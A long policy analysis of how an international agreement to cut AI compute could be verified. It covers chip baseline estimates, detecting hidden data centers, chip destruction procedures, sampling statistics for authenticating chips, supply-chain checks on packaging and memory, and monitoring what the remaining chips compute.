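Estimates of Huawei's output of Ascend chips in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, Bernstein, an investment research firm, 700,000, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, about 805,000. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely from Chinese parts, whereas Huawei had also been using imported parts.

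Epoch AI relies mostly on SemiAnalysis's work because it is the most detailed. Epoch AI converts about 800,000 chips into 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000. The Commerce Department's figure would fall far below that range, so the range covers only the uncertainty that remains after Epoch AI has chosen which source to trust. A verifier who had not chosen a source would need a wider range.

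A baseline that listed only finished chips would also miss stockpiled dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, which a party could turn into working chips after the cut. SemiAnalysis reported that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Huawei's 910C chip uses two dies, so the stockpile could have supplied about 1.45 million 910Cs if Huawei had found enough memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpiles in 2026.

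Estimates of American compute also have large errors. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Google's own TPU chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 3.1 million to 4.5 million. The width of that interval is more than twice Huawei's estimated output for 2025. For Amazon's Trainium2, an Epoch AI model based on the size of known data centers gave 1.9 million chips, while Amazon disclosed 1.4 million. Chinese officials would therefore have good reason to ask for more evidence than American companies' public statements.

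Ordinary bookkeeping mistakes can be just as large. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other". According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the error added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the estimated world total. Governments can demand documents that Epoch AI cannot, but it is unclear how much better their counts are today. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk could only hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate.

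### Finding facilities that nobody declared

Records can show that chips are missing without showing where they are. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied how well outsiders could find the buildings. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit. They started from Epoch AI's data, which tied 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. (These totals match Epoch AI's figures in H100-equivalents, so they probably measure capacity and not individual chips.)

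Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The limit is only as reliable as the ownership records. These may list a legitimate owner for a smuggled chip, because the vendor recorded a sale to a company that then passed the chip on. Chips' owners are also much easier to identify than their locations. Epoch AI's catalog of data centers accounted for only 15 percent of the 20.2 million, partly because Epoch AI had concentrated on the largest sites.

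Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that satellites and other methods can find most data centers with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller data centers are much harder to detect.

Cooling is the main reason large data centers are easier to spot than small ones. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has to remove the same amount of heat, using large chiller plants or rows of cooling towers that make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building may cover just 2,000 square meters. Such large cooling equipment stands out at a building that small, since only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. With 1,000 H100s, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels. With 100, everything fits in a 12-meter container whose cooling units resemble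 ordinary air conditioning.

Power use also becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller. AI data centers draw a steady load day and night, unlike most offices. At 10 megawatts, an analyst with utility records would have to distinguish an AI site from between 335 and 1,325 other data centers worldwide, along with smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites. At 100 kilowatts, millions of businesses have a similar load.

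The detection limit is measured in megawatts, so the amount of compute that fits under it depends on how efficient the chips are. A 10-megawatt site would hold about 12,400 H100-equivalents at Abilene's ratio and about 2,700 at Wuhu's. A party that relies on older or weaker chips would therefore find it harder to hide a given amount of compute, and the amount that fits under the limit will rise as chips improve.

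The satellite result comes from very little data. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a program Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The four misses show that small sites are a problem, but not where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts the program starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

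A program that identifies known data centers reliably could still produce many false leads when searching a whole country. If it examined 100,000 large buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 buildings by other means.

All of this assumes that nobody is hiding compute. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined state could defeat several of the methods, and that no one could then rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide, but stress that the whole question needs more research. If verifiers also tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for existing hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts.

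Koopmanschap and Barten focused on single facilities large enough to train a dangerous AI system. A ceiling on total holdings is harder to police in one respect, because many small sites can breach it together. The 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents in the earlier example would fill 100 sites of 5,000 each, and satellites might miss every one. But 100 sites need 100 sets of deliveries, electricity connections and technicians, so the other side has many more chances to hear about one of them.

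### Satellites, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections

Satellites can photograph a site without anyone granting access to it, and their images are good for checking a company's claims about a site that analysts already know about. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Images taken before the roof goes on can also show the floor plan.

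Satellites are much less useful for finding data centers from scratch or monitoring what happens inside finished ones. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, but the *Methodology* for its data center catalog explains that it often needs a document such as a building permit to find the right address. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI admits it misses obscure sites, and that data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute. At Abilene's ratio of compute to power, a single site just under that size could hold more than 120,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites can in principle detect data centers as small as 10 megawatts, but existing catalogs fall far short of that.

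Thermal images could also help. SatVu (2025), a company that sells them, claims that one of its images shows how active a data center in Rockdale, Texas, was when the image was taken. But heat alone does not distinguish AI from bitcoin mining, and the Rockdale site belongs to a bitcoin mining company.

Intelligence agencies can combine satellite images with customs data, financial transactions, intercepted communications and human sources. Interception is less helpful for detecting training runs because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, their heavy data traffic passes between chips inside the building, and little of it reaches the outside. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be near the site, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. Intelligence is also hard to use in a dispute, because a government that shows its evidence may expose the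 source, but if it withholds the evidence, others have to take its word.

Whistleblowers can report violations that outsiders can't detect, such as a false inventory. Wasil and colleagues suggest protecting them legally and rewarding them, and cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million after reporting misconduct at Merrill Lynch. This precedent applies poorly to a secret government facility, whose staff might face prison for talking to foreigners. Wasil and colleagues also recommend regular in-person interviews, in case an employer blocks other contact. Interviews would reach only the employees whom verifiers know about, and a smaller facility has fewer people who could talk.

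Only inspectors can open the racks, count the chips and read their serial numbers. But they need to know which building to visit and get permission to enter it. Satellite images could help them choose, as they already do for nuclear inspectors. Whether a party must admit inspectors to sites it never declared is a separate question. Once inspectors had counted the chips at a few declared sites, analysts would know how much compute each country gets from a megawatt, and could correct their estimates for buildings that nobody has entered.

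## How could inspectors confirm that the agreed compute has been removed?

Once both sides accept a baseline, the state has to take chips out of service. In the running example, it gives up 5 million of its 10 million chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 5 million would have cost about $156 billion. A government that stands to lose that much will look for alternatives to destroying the chips, and inspectors would need to do more checking to verify those alternatives.

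### Five ways to take chips out of use

The times in this table are rough guesses.

| Method | What inspectors see | How the state could undo it | Economic value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Identified chips go into a shredder and fragments come out | Only by obtaining new chips | Everything except scrap |
| Disabling | A broken part or a software lock | By repairing the chip or breaking the lock, in hours to months | Most of it, or little if the chip keeps some uses |
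| Sealed storage | Crates whose seals are intact at each visit | By opening the crates and reinstalling the chips, in weeks | Whatever the chips would have earned in the meantime |
| Powering off | Dark racks and meters near zero | By switching the power back on, in hours or days | The same, plus the cost of an idle building |
| Transfer | Chips leave one site and arrive at another | By shipping them back or using them remotely | Little or none |

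Inspectors don't need to return after chips are destroyed, but the destruction has to include the right parts. In an AI chip, stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the processor in one package. That memory is scarce in China, so cutting up only the circuit boards might leave memory worth salvaging. Inspectors should see the whole package broken into pieces. A state that destroys its chips instead of storing them also can't put them back into use if the other side turns out to have cheated.

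Sealed storage keeps that insurance for both sides, but it also lets either return to its old level of compute within weeks of leaving the agreement. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article VI*, part of a draft treaty that accompanies a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, gives the life cycle of an AI chip as typically only a few years. A chip stored for three years is therefore close to obsolete, and its owner loses almost as much money as if it had been destroyed. Storage makes more sense for a short pause, or for the first months of a cut, when the parties may still be arguing about the baseline. They could destroy the stored chips later.

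Powering chips off in place is the easiest method to arrange and the easiest to reverse. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft treaty would gather AI chips in declared facilities, partly so that outsiders can verify that unsafe ones are off. Electricity meters and thermal cameras can help, but they work much better on a whole building than on part of one. A hall of 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts. If the entire hall is supposed to be off and the operator secretly runs 1,000 chips, the meter shows one megawatt where there should be almost nothing. If only half the hall is supposed to be off, that megawatt is about 2 percent of the legitimate load and could be mistaken for a normal rise in workload.

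Disabling chips can range from severing a connector to adding a few lines of code. The US government has considered a mild form of disabling for exports. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* describes a draft rule from March 2026 under which some installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could be exempt from needing a license. The exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to use software that stopped anyone from linking them into a cluster.

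*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) describes a similar limit that uses networking equipment. The operator arranges the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group. The links between groups are too slow for large training runs but fast enough to serve text to users. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor modifications to existing technology, though better methods of training over slow connections could defeat it. They are less confident about software locks, which could be very difficult to make robust on existing hardware against a determined state. Both methods restrict how the state uses its chips but leave its computing capacity unchanged, so only damage to the chip itself should count toward a cut.

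Transfer preserves nearly all of the chips' value because someone keeps using them. Under the proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger monitored data center, but they would keep remote access. This would make monitoring easier without reducing anyone's compute. Even a sale abroad reduces the seller's compute only if the seller can't rent the chips back.

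Someone also has to check that the chips stay where they were sent. Wasil and colleagues suggest adapting the US State Department's Blue Lantern program, which checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a transfer of AI chips can be verified today if the sending state can tolerate the risk of misuse. Two rivals that are cutting compute because they distrust each other would probably not send each other chips on those terms.

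### A procedure for one batch of chips

Most steps are the same for every method, so destruction can serve as the example. Suppose the state wants to scrap 50,000 chips from one building.

1. Notify. The state announces the work in advance, perhaps 15 days as under the CFE Treaty, and lists the type, serial number and rack position of every chip. The other side compares the list with the baseline. If a number is missing from the baseline, the state has to explain why it never declared that chip.
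2. Tag and count. Inspectors count the chips and put a numbered seal on each server. With eight chips to a server, they need 6,250 seals. The owner takes out the storage drives first. The memory on AI chips goes blank without power, so the inspectors handle hardware that no longer holds customers' data.
3. Authenticate. Because smugglers have copied serial numbers before, inspectors pick chips at random, put them in a test machine that they control and run a known calculation. They compare the speed, memory and power draw with those of a genuine chip. They can also cut a few open, since the state is giving them up anyway.
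4. Maintain custody. Between the test and the shredder, the chips stay in sealed containers under cameras and guards from both sides. A short trip leaves fewer chances for a swap, so a mobile shredder at the site is better than a plant across the country.
5. Observe removal. Inspectors check the seals, count the servers again and watch them go in. They weigh the debris and look for intact packages.
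6. Record it. Both sides sign a list of the destroyed serial numbers, and the shared database marks each one as gone. If a number turns up in a working machine years later, either the record is false or someone has copied the number.
7. Close the site. Inspectors walk through the emptied hall and read the meters. If the building is to stay in use for something else, they note its remaining power and cooling, because it could take replacement chips.

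Security officials will object to foreigners in the data hall. New START inspections faced a similar problem. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the host opened the front end of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. The owner of AI chips could wheel the servers out to a loading bay and let inspectors into the hall only once it was empty, so that they never saw the cluster's layout.

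Authentication is the step with the least arms control experience to draw on, but it has a commercial precedent. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that US export licenses for Nvidia's H200 chips required a third-party laboratory headquartered in the United States to verify every shipment to China. Such a laboratory can ask Nvidia what a genuine H200 looks like. American inspectors testing Huawei chips would have to rely on a manufacturer in the country they were checking, so they would need reference chips from an independent source, such as chips bought on the open market before the agreement.

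### What works now and what needs new equipment

Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that declared chips don't leave the site. The procedure for destruction uses ordinary seals, scales and shredders. The test machine would take some preparation, mostly because both sides have to agree on who builds it.

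Methods that leave the chips intact depend more on new equipment. Scher and Thiergart estimate that specialised sensors to measure properties such as chips' power draw and network traffic would take one to two years. Chips could also report their own location, by timing their responses to servers around the world, which would save inspectors many visits. But each chip would sign its reports with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location, so Scher and Thiergart expect such chips to need better protection against tampering. Another option is a secure processor placed beside an existing chip to control, for instance, which other chips the existing one can communicate with. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it.

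*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on an estimate that on-chip mechanisms able to withstand a competent state would take two to five years. That estimate was more than a year old when the group cited it, and the group knew of no significant progress since. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, gives a more hopeful assessment. It describes a monitoring system that operators could add to existing AI hardware and, in principle, build from off-the-shelf parts. The system would still need people on site, because it depends on guards, access controls and inspections to ensure that the devices are correctly wired.

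Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. A government that wanted a verifiable cut next year would therefore have to accept either the destruction of hardware, or stored hardware and switched-off data centers that inspectors visit repeatedly.

### How many chips to test

Inspectors can count every server, but testing every chip would take too long, so they test a random sample. If each test took ten minutes, 100 machines running day and night would take almost a year to test 5 million chips.

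Suppose a fraction $f$ of the chips are false. A randomly chosen chip is genuine with probability $1-f$, and $n$ of them are all genuine with probability of about $(1-f)^n$. The chance of finding at least one false chip is therefore

$$P \approx 1-(1-f)^n$$

This is an approximation because inspectors don't put a tested chip back in the pile, but with 5 million chips the difference is negligible. Solving for $n$ gives the sample needed:

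$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

| False share of 5 million chips | Number of false chips | Sample for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 50,000 | 299 |
| 0.2 percent | 10,000 | 1,497 |
| 0.02 percent | 1,000 | About 14,980 |

For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false chip, inspectors would need to test about $3/f$ chips, where $f$ is the fraction that are false. The size of the pile hardly matters, so 299 tests would be enough to detect a 1 percent fraud even among 50 million chips. For a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of 10,000 false chips among 5 million, inspectors would need 2,301 tests.

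If 1,497 chips all pass, a state with 10,000 false chips in the batch would have had only a 5 percent chance of getting that result. This does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the state is honest, since a state with 500 false chips would usually have passed too.

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Under this standard, verification should detect any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator its benefit. By that measure, 10,000 hidden chips barely matter, because they are 0.2 percent of a ceiling of 5 million.

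Chips that inspectors miss matter much more if the fear is a secret training run than if it is the balance of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit new training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calculates that 16 H100s would need two years to do that much computation. At the same utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need a little over a day. Negotiators worried about the balance of compute could therefore stop at a few hundred tests, but those worried about a single dangerous run would want thousands.

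The formula holds only if the selection is random and the test never misses. Suppose the 5 million chips come from 50 sites, with 100,000 at each, and all 10,000 false ones are at the same site. If inspectors visit five sites at random and test 300 chips at each, they have only a 10 percent chance of visiting the site with the false chips. If they test 30 chips at every site, they do the same number of tests but have about a 96 percent chance of finding a false chip, because one in ten at the bad site is false. They should also choose which chips to test after tagging, when the host can no longer rearrange them. And if a cheat would fill whole servers with fakes, testing eight chips from one server reveals little more than testing one.

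An imperfect test lowers the chance of detection just as a smaller fraud would. If the test catches each false chip with probability $d$, the chance of catching at least one becomes $1-(1-fd)^n$. A test that misses half of the false chips at random would raise the sample needed to detect a 0.2 percent fraud from 1,497 to 2,995. But if the state has found a kind of fake that always passes, $d$ is zero and no sample is large enough. Inspectors therefore have good reason to cut some of the chips open and to keep the exact tests secret until the day of the inspection.

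### Which chips should count

A state can also hand over genuine chips that it doesn't need. How much this helps the state depends on the unit used to measure the cut. In an example with invented figures, a state has 2 million old chips, each equal to 0.3 H100s and drawing 400 watts, and 2 million new ones, each equal to 2.5 H100s and drawing 1,400 watts. The state has to cut by half and gives up its old chips first.

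| What the state must halve | Old chips given up | New chips given up | Compute lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 million | None | 11 percent |
| Electrical power | 2 million | About 714,000 | 43 percent |
| Performance in H100-equivalents | 2 million | 880,000 | 50 percent |

A chip count is the easiest measure to verify but gives by far the worst result. Power is better, and outsiders can measure it without opening a rack. But operators can run chips below their maximum power with relatively little loss of speed, and newer chips do more work per watt, so a power limit becomes looser with each generation. Performance is closest to what the parties care about, although specifications overstate the performance of some chips more than others. A sensible agreement would set the cut in H100-equivalents and use the chip count and power readings as checks.

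This choice of unit also largely prevents a party from meeting its target by scrapping obsolete chips. If a party's stock has tripled every year, as Epoch AI estimates the world's did in 2025, everything it had three years ago amounts to less than 4 percent of its present capacity, so scrapping all of it would contribute little to a 50 percent target. A party whose stock has grown slowly could meet more of its target this way.

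Chips due for retirement are more awkward because they work until they are retired. If the state would have retired 1 million of its 10 million chips this year anyway, a cut of 5 million removes only 4 million that it would have kept. The parties could accept this, since the state still ends the year at its ceiling. If they want equal sacrifice, they could give less credit for chips above a certain age, which requires only the manufacturing dates.

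The state could claim credit for scrapping chips that had already failed, as with the 2 million broken chips in the first example, or it could describe working chips as failed to keep them outside the ceiling. An inspector can't always tell whether a chip has failed, because many faulty chips go on running. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) examined defective AI accelerators that were running training workloads and sometimes gave wrong results. The median rate was 916,000 incorrect outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours. A chip with that fault would almost certainly pass an hour's test, and it would still be of some use to anyone willing to check its work. The safest rule is that chips the owner calls failed earn no credit but are shredded anyway, so that owners have no reason to exaggerate the number.

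Negotiators could avoid much of this by not letting the state choose which chips to give up. The agreement could require the same percentage cut for every type of chip and let the other side draw the serial numbers at random. On average, the state would then lose old, faulty and healthy chips in proportion to its holdings. Removing single chips from thousands of working servers would be expensive, so the draw should be for whole racks or buildings. If the draw included only a few large buildings, though, one side could easily lose much better chips than the other, and the parties would have to settle the difference in H100-equivalents.

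## What has to be monitored after the cut?

Once the state in the running example has scrapped 5 million of its 10 million chips, it can buy new ones. The parties therefore have to keep checking compliance with the ceiling for as long as the agreement lasts. How often they need to check depends on how fast a party could rebuild its stock.

### How quickly new chips could undo a cut

Suppose a party with a stock $S$ gives up a fraction $r$ of it, and what remains then grows by a factor of $g$ each year with nothing to restrain it. After $t$ years the party has $(1-r)S g^t$. It is back where it started when that equals $S$, which happens after

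$$t = \frac{\ln\left(1/(1-r)\right)}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

If the stock doubles every year, a 50 percent cut lasts 12 months. If it triples, the cut lasts about 7.6 months.

The best current estimate of $g$ for the world is a little under 3. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecast that growth in 2026 would be similar to 2025, when the stock tripled, because the largest cloud companies were again planning to raise capital spending by about 70 percent. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Growth in the total stock can be worked out from this growth in sales. If the stock went from 1 unit to 3 in 2025, buyers added 2 units. If they add 2.5 times as much in 2026, or 5 units, the stock goes from 3 units to 8, a factor of about 2.7. In November, Epoch AI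 put growth in computing capacity over a year at a similar factor, 2.6.

An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3 is probably too high now, because it includes the surge in sales after ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further during 2026, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant and thinks it could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

A single party's compute can grow faster than the world's total. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI's compute rose from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during 2025, a factor of 4.4. At that rate, a party whose compute was cut by 50 percent would return to its original level in less than six months.

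The formula is also too optimistic in one respect. It assumes that a party with half as many chips will buy half as many new ones, but a cut in chips does nothing to the factories that make them. Suppose instead that the party keeps buying at the pace it had planned before the cut. Its purchases after $t$ years add up to $S(g^t-1)$, and it has recovered once they equal the $rS$ that it gave up:

$$t = \frac{\ln(1+r)}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

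| Growth factor | 50% cut, purchases shrink with the stock | 50% cut, purchases go ahead as planned | 90% cut, purchases shrink with the stock | 90% cut, purchases go ahead as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 7.0 months | 40 months | 11 months |
| 2.7 | 8.4 months | 4.9 months | 28 months | 7.8 months |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 4.4 months | 25 months | 7.0 months |

If purchases go ahead as planned, they would offset even a 90 percent cut in less than eight months at the current growth rate. Limits on new supply would therefore matter more than the depth of the cut.

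### Watching the supply of new chips

Few companies make the three critical components of an AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the leading US designs use logic wafers from TSMC, which are the silicon discs that hold the processors, and high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also does the advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory.

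Packaging is probably the best stage to watch. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's supply of this packaging and a similar share of high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic. Inspectors at a wafer factory would mostly see processors for phones and PCs, whereas nearly everything on the packaging line is for AI. Packaging also takes place about eight weeks before a chip ships, so an unexplained rise in output would give inspectors some warning. Installation adds a little more time. CoreWeave, a cloud company, needed about three months to get delivered hardware running in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year.

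At the packaging plant, inspectors could compare the wafers that go in with the chips that come out. The weak point is scrap, because some chips always fail and a manufacturer could divert good chips by recording them as rejects. Epoch AI estimates roughly 600,000 packaging wafers worldwide for 2025. If each one yielded 15 good chips (an invented figure), the total would be 9 million, and recording 5 percent of them as rejects would allow 450,000 to be diverted. Inspectors would therefore have to count the rejects and watch someone destroy them.

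Memory deliveries can be used as a cross-check, because the number of memory stacks that arrive should match the number of chips that leave. The main gap is stockpiled memory. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new US export controls restricted the trade. At eight stacks per chip, that would be enough for 875,000 chips. A baseline would have to include stockpiled memory as well as stockpiled dies.

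Under an agreement between the United States and China, Taiwan and South Korea would also have to agree to the checks, because TSMC is Taiwanese and SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, and Taiwan would be very reluctant to let Chinese officials into its most valuable factories. Inspectors from a third country might be acceptable. China's own chip plants are outside this supply chain, and the United States would want equal access to them.

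After packaging, verifiers could follow each chip by its serial number to the data center. They would need to record each chip's type as well as the number of chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI found that the compute in those shipments doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. The third-quarter shipments came to 2 million H100-equivalents, which is 40 percent of the example state's ceiling.

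Checks on installation could use the simple rule that an owner may install a new chip only after destroying old ones with the same total performance. Most of these checks would involve the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI finds that their share has grown from 63 percent in early 2024.

The rule would greatly reduce demand for chips. If chips last five years, a state with a ceiling of 5 million would need about 1 million replacements a year. Without the agreement, it would have added 17 million in the first year, assuming its stock grew by a factor of 2.7. Its suppliers would look for other buyers, and countries outside the agreement could build up large stocks unless the suppliers' governments also limited exports.

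### When verifiers need to know what the chips are doing

Use monitoring is necessary only if the agreement restricts what the remaining chips may do, for example by prohibiting large training runs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how to do this. The RAND working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Verifiers have to establish that declared work is what the operator claims and follows the rules, and that no undeclared work is going on in known data centers or at hidden sites. The paper proposes six layers of verification.

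| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a trustworthy record of what it runs | A rival may have made the chip, and owners may have to replace insecure ones |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
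| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, and verifiers compare it with the declared work | Verifiers need separate trusted computers to check the work |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
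| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues consider the layers largely independent and believe that a full version of any one of them could verify compliance by itself. If a cheat has a 30 percent chance of getting past each of three independent layers, it has only a 2.7 percent chance of getting past all three. But some layers share weaknesses. Taps and sensors both rely on trusted computers for the analysis, and a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programs and interviews. The layers together therefore probably give less protection than they would if they were fully independent.

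### Declaring work and rerunning part of it

Outside verifiers can check declared work without watching every chip. The operator logs each job, including which chips it used, for how long, and with what code and data. During a training run, the operator also saves copies of the model at intervals. The verifiers then pick an interval at random, load the copy saved at its start onto a trusted cluster (a small group of computers that both sides guard), repeat the training, and check whether the result matches the copy saved at its end.

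Verifiers also have to account for all the time available on the chips, which researchers call compute accounting. A data center with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the operator can account for 98 percent of those hours, about 1.4 million are left unexplained. A training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s working at half their peak 8-bit rate, so the unexplained hours are enough for five such runs. To rule out even one, verifiers would have to get the unexplained share below 0.4 percent.

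Operators could try to defeat this accounting by exaggerating how much computing a job needed. If a job that takes 600 chips is logged as taking 1,000, the other 400 are free for something else, and a rerun may still give the right answer. Verifiers would therefore need a good estimate of how efficiently each job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Operators might also design code or data that passes a partial rerun but conceals other work. AI computations can give slightly different results each time, even in honest reruns, so verifiers have to accept near matches, and an operator can exploit that tolerance to cheat.

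Power readings alone probably can't show what a chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that verifiers could identify a job from its power use if a state were trying to deceive them. They are more hopeful if verifiers get temporary access to the code, because the verifiers could then record what known jobs look like and compare other jobs with them.

Much of the equipment still needs development. Chips with built-in security need a way to prove that a finished chip matches its published design, and the leading chipmakers have to adopt designs that both sides have vetted. Researchers have to show that the traffic network taps record between chips is enough to prove that a cluster ran only the declared job. Sensors need enclosures that reveal tampering. Baker and colleagues found a plausible approach to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical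 layers until there is substantial progress. They want governments and companies to pay for pilot projects and for teams that try to break the systems. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner.

Confidentiality is a further limit, because a rerun requires the real model, code and data, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. The company has to trust that nothing leaks from the cluster. Baker and colleagues would leave smaller projects out of the system and have both sides vet every device. For devices that could also shut chips down, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any use, since otherwise whoever controlled the monitoring would have a great deal of power over everyone else's AI.

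### Two designs from the same institute

The most complete proposal for an agreement with continuous monitoring is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI. It would restrict training rather than cut compute as such, and chips could keep running existing AI systems. It would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above $10^{22}$. The upper limit is strict by current standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute to train.

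To enforce these limits, the agreement would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Governments would find existing chips, consolidate them in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access, mainly to tell whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips could reduce the number of inspections. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, and each could also do its own checks.

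The threshold of 16 chips makes verification much harder than it would be for a simple cap. An error of a few thousand chips is tolerable under a cap of 5 million, but a single hidden room with 20 chips violates Scher's agreement.

Naci Cankaya's working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, addresses the narrower problem of how a rival could monitor chips in an existing data center without learning its secrets. Network taps would record the traffic between the chips. The operator would keep the recordings and give the verifier only a hash of each one, a short code that does not reveal the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed the recording. The verifier could later name a random sample of recordings, which the operator would have to enter into a sealed computer system inside the facility. That system would rerun the work, check it against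 the rules and release only an answer in a format agreed in advance.

Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, because each could supply its own processors, which would repeat the same calculations and compare results. The system would still rely on guards, and the verifier's sensors would raise an alarm if the servers gave off suspicious radio or sound signals.

Cankaya doesn't try to make cheating impossible. The aim is deterrence, which works when

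$$p \times C > G$$

where $p$ is the chance of detection, $C$ is the cost of getting caught and $G$ is the gain from cheating. Random checks can make $p$ high at little cost, because a secret project involves so many separate computations. If the verifier checks one computation in 10,000 and a project needs 100,000, the chance of picking at least one is above 99.99 percent. This holds only if the taps recorded all the work and the check recognises a violation when it sees one. A state could also practise in secret on a copy of the system until it found a trick that worked.

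False alarms are a harder problem for this design. Cankaya expects it to screen millions of computations a day. If one in a million gave a false alarm, there would be several a day, and the verifier would have to work out whether each was a hardware fault or an attempt to cheat. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every alarm as a violation, but dismissing them all would let a cheat claim a malfunction. The parties would need to agree on a procedure for investigating alarms, and Cankaya asks other experts to suggest one.

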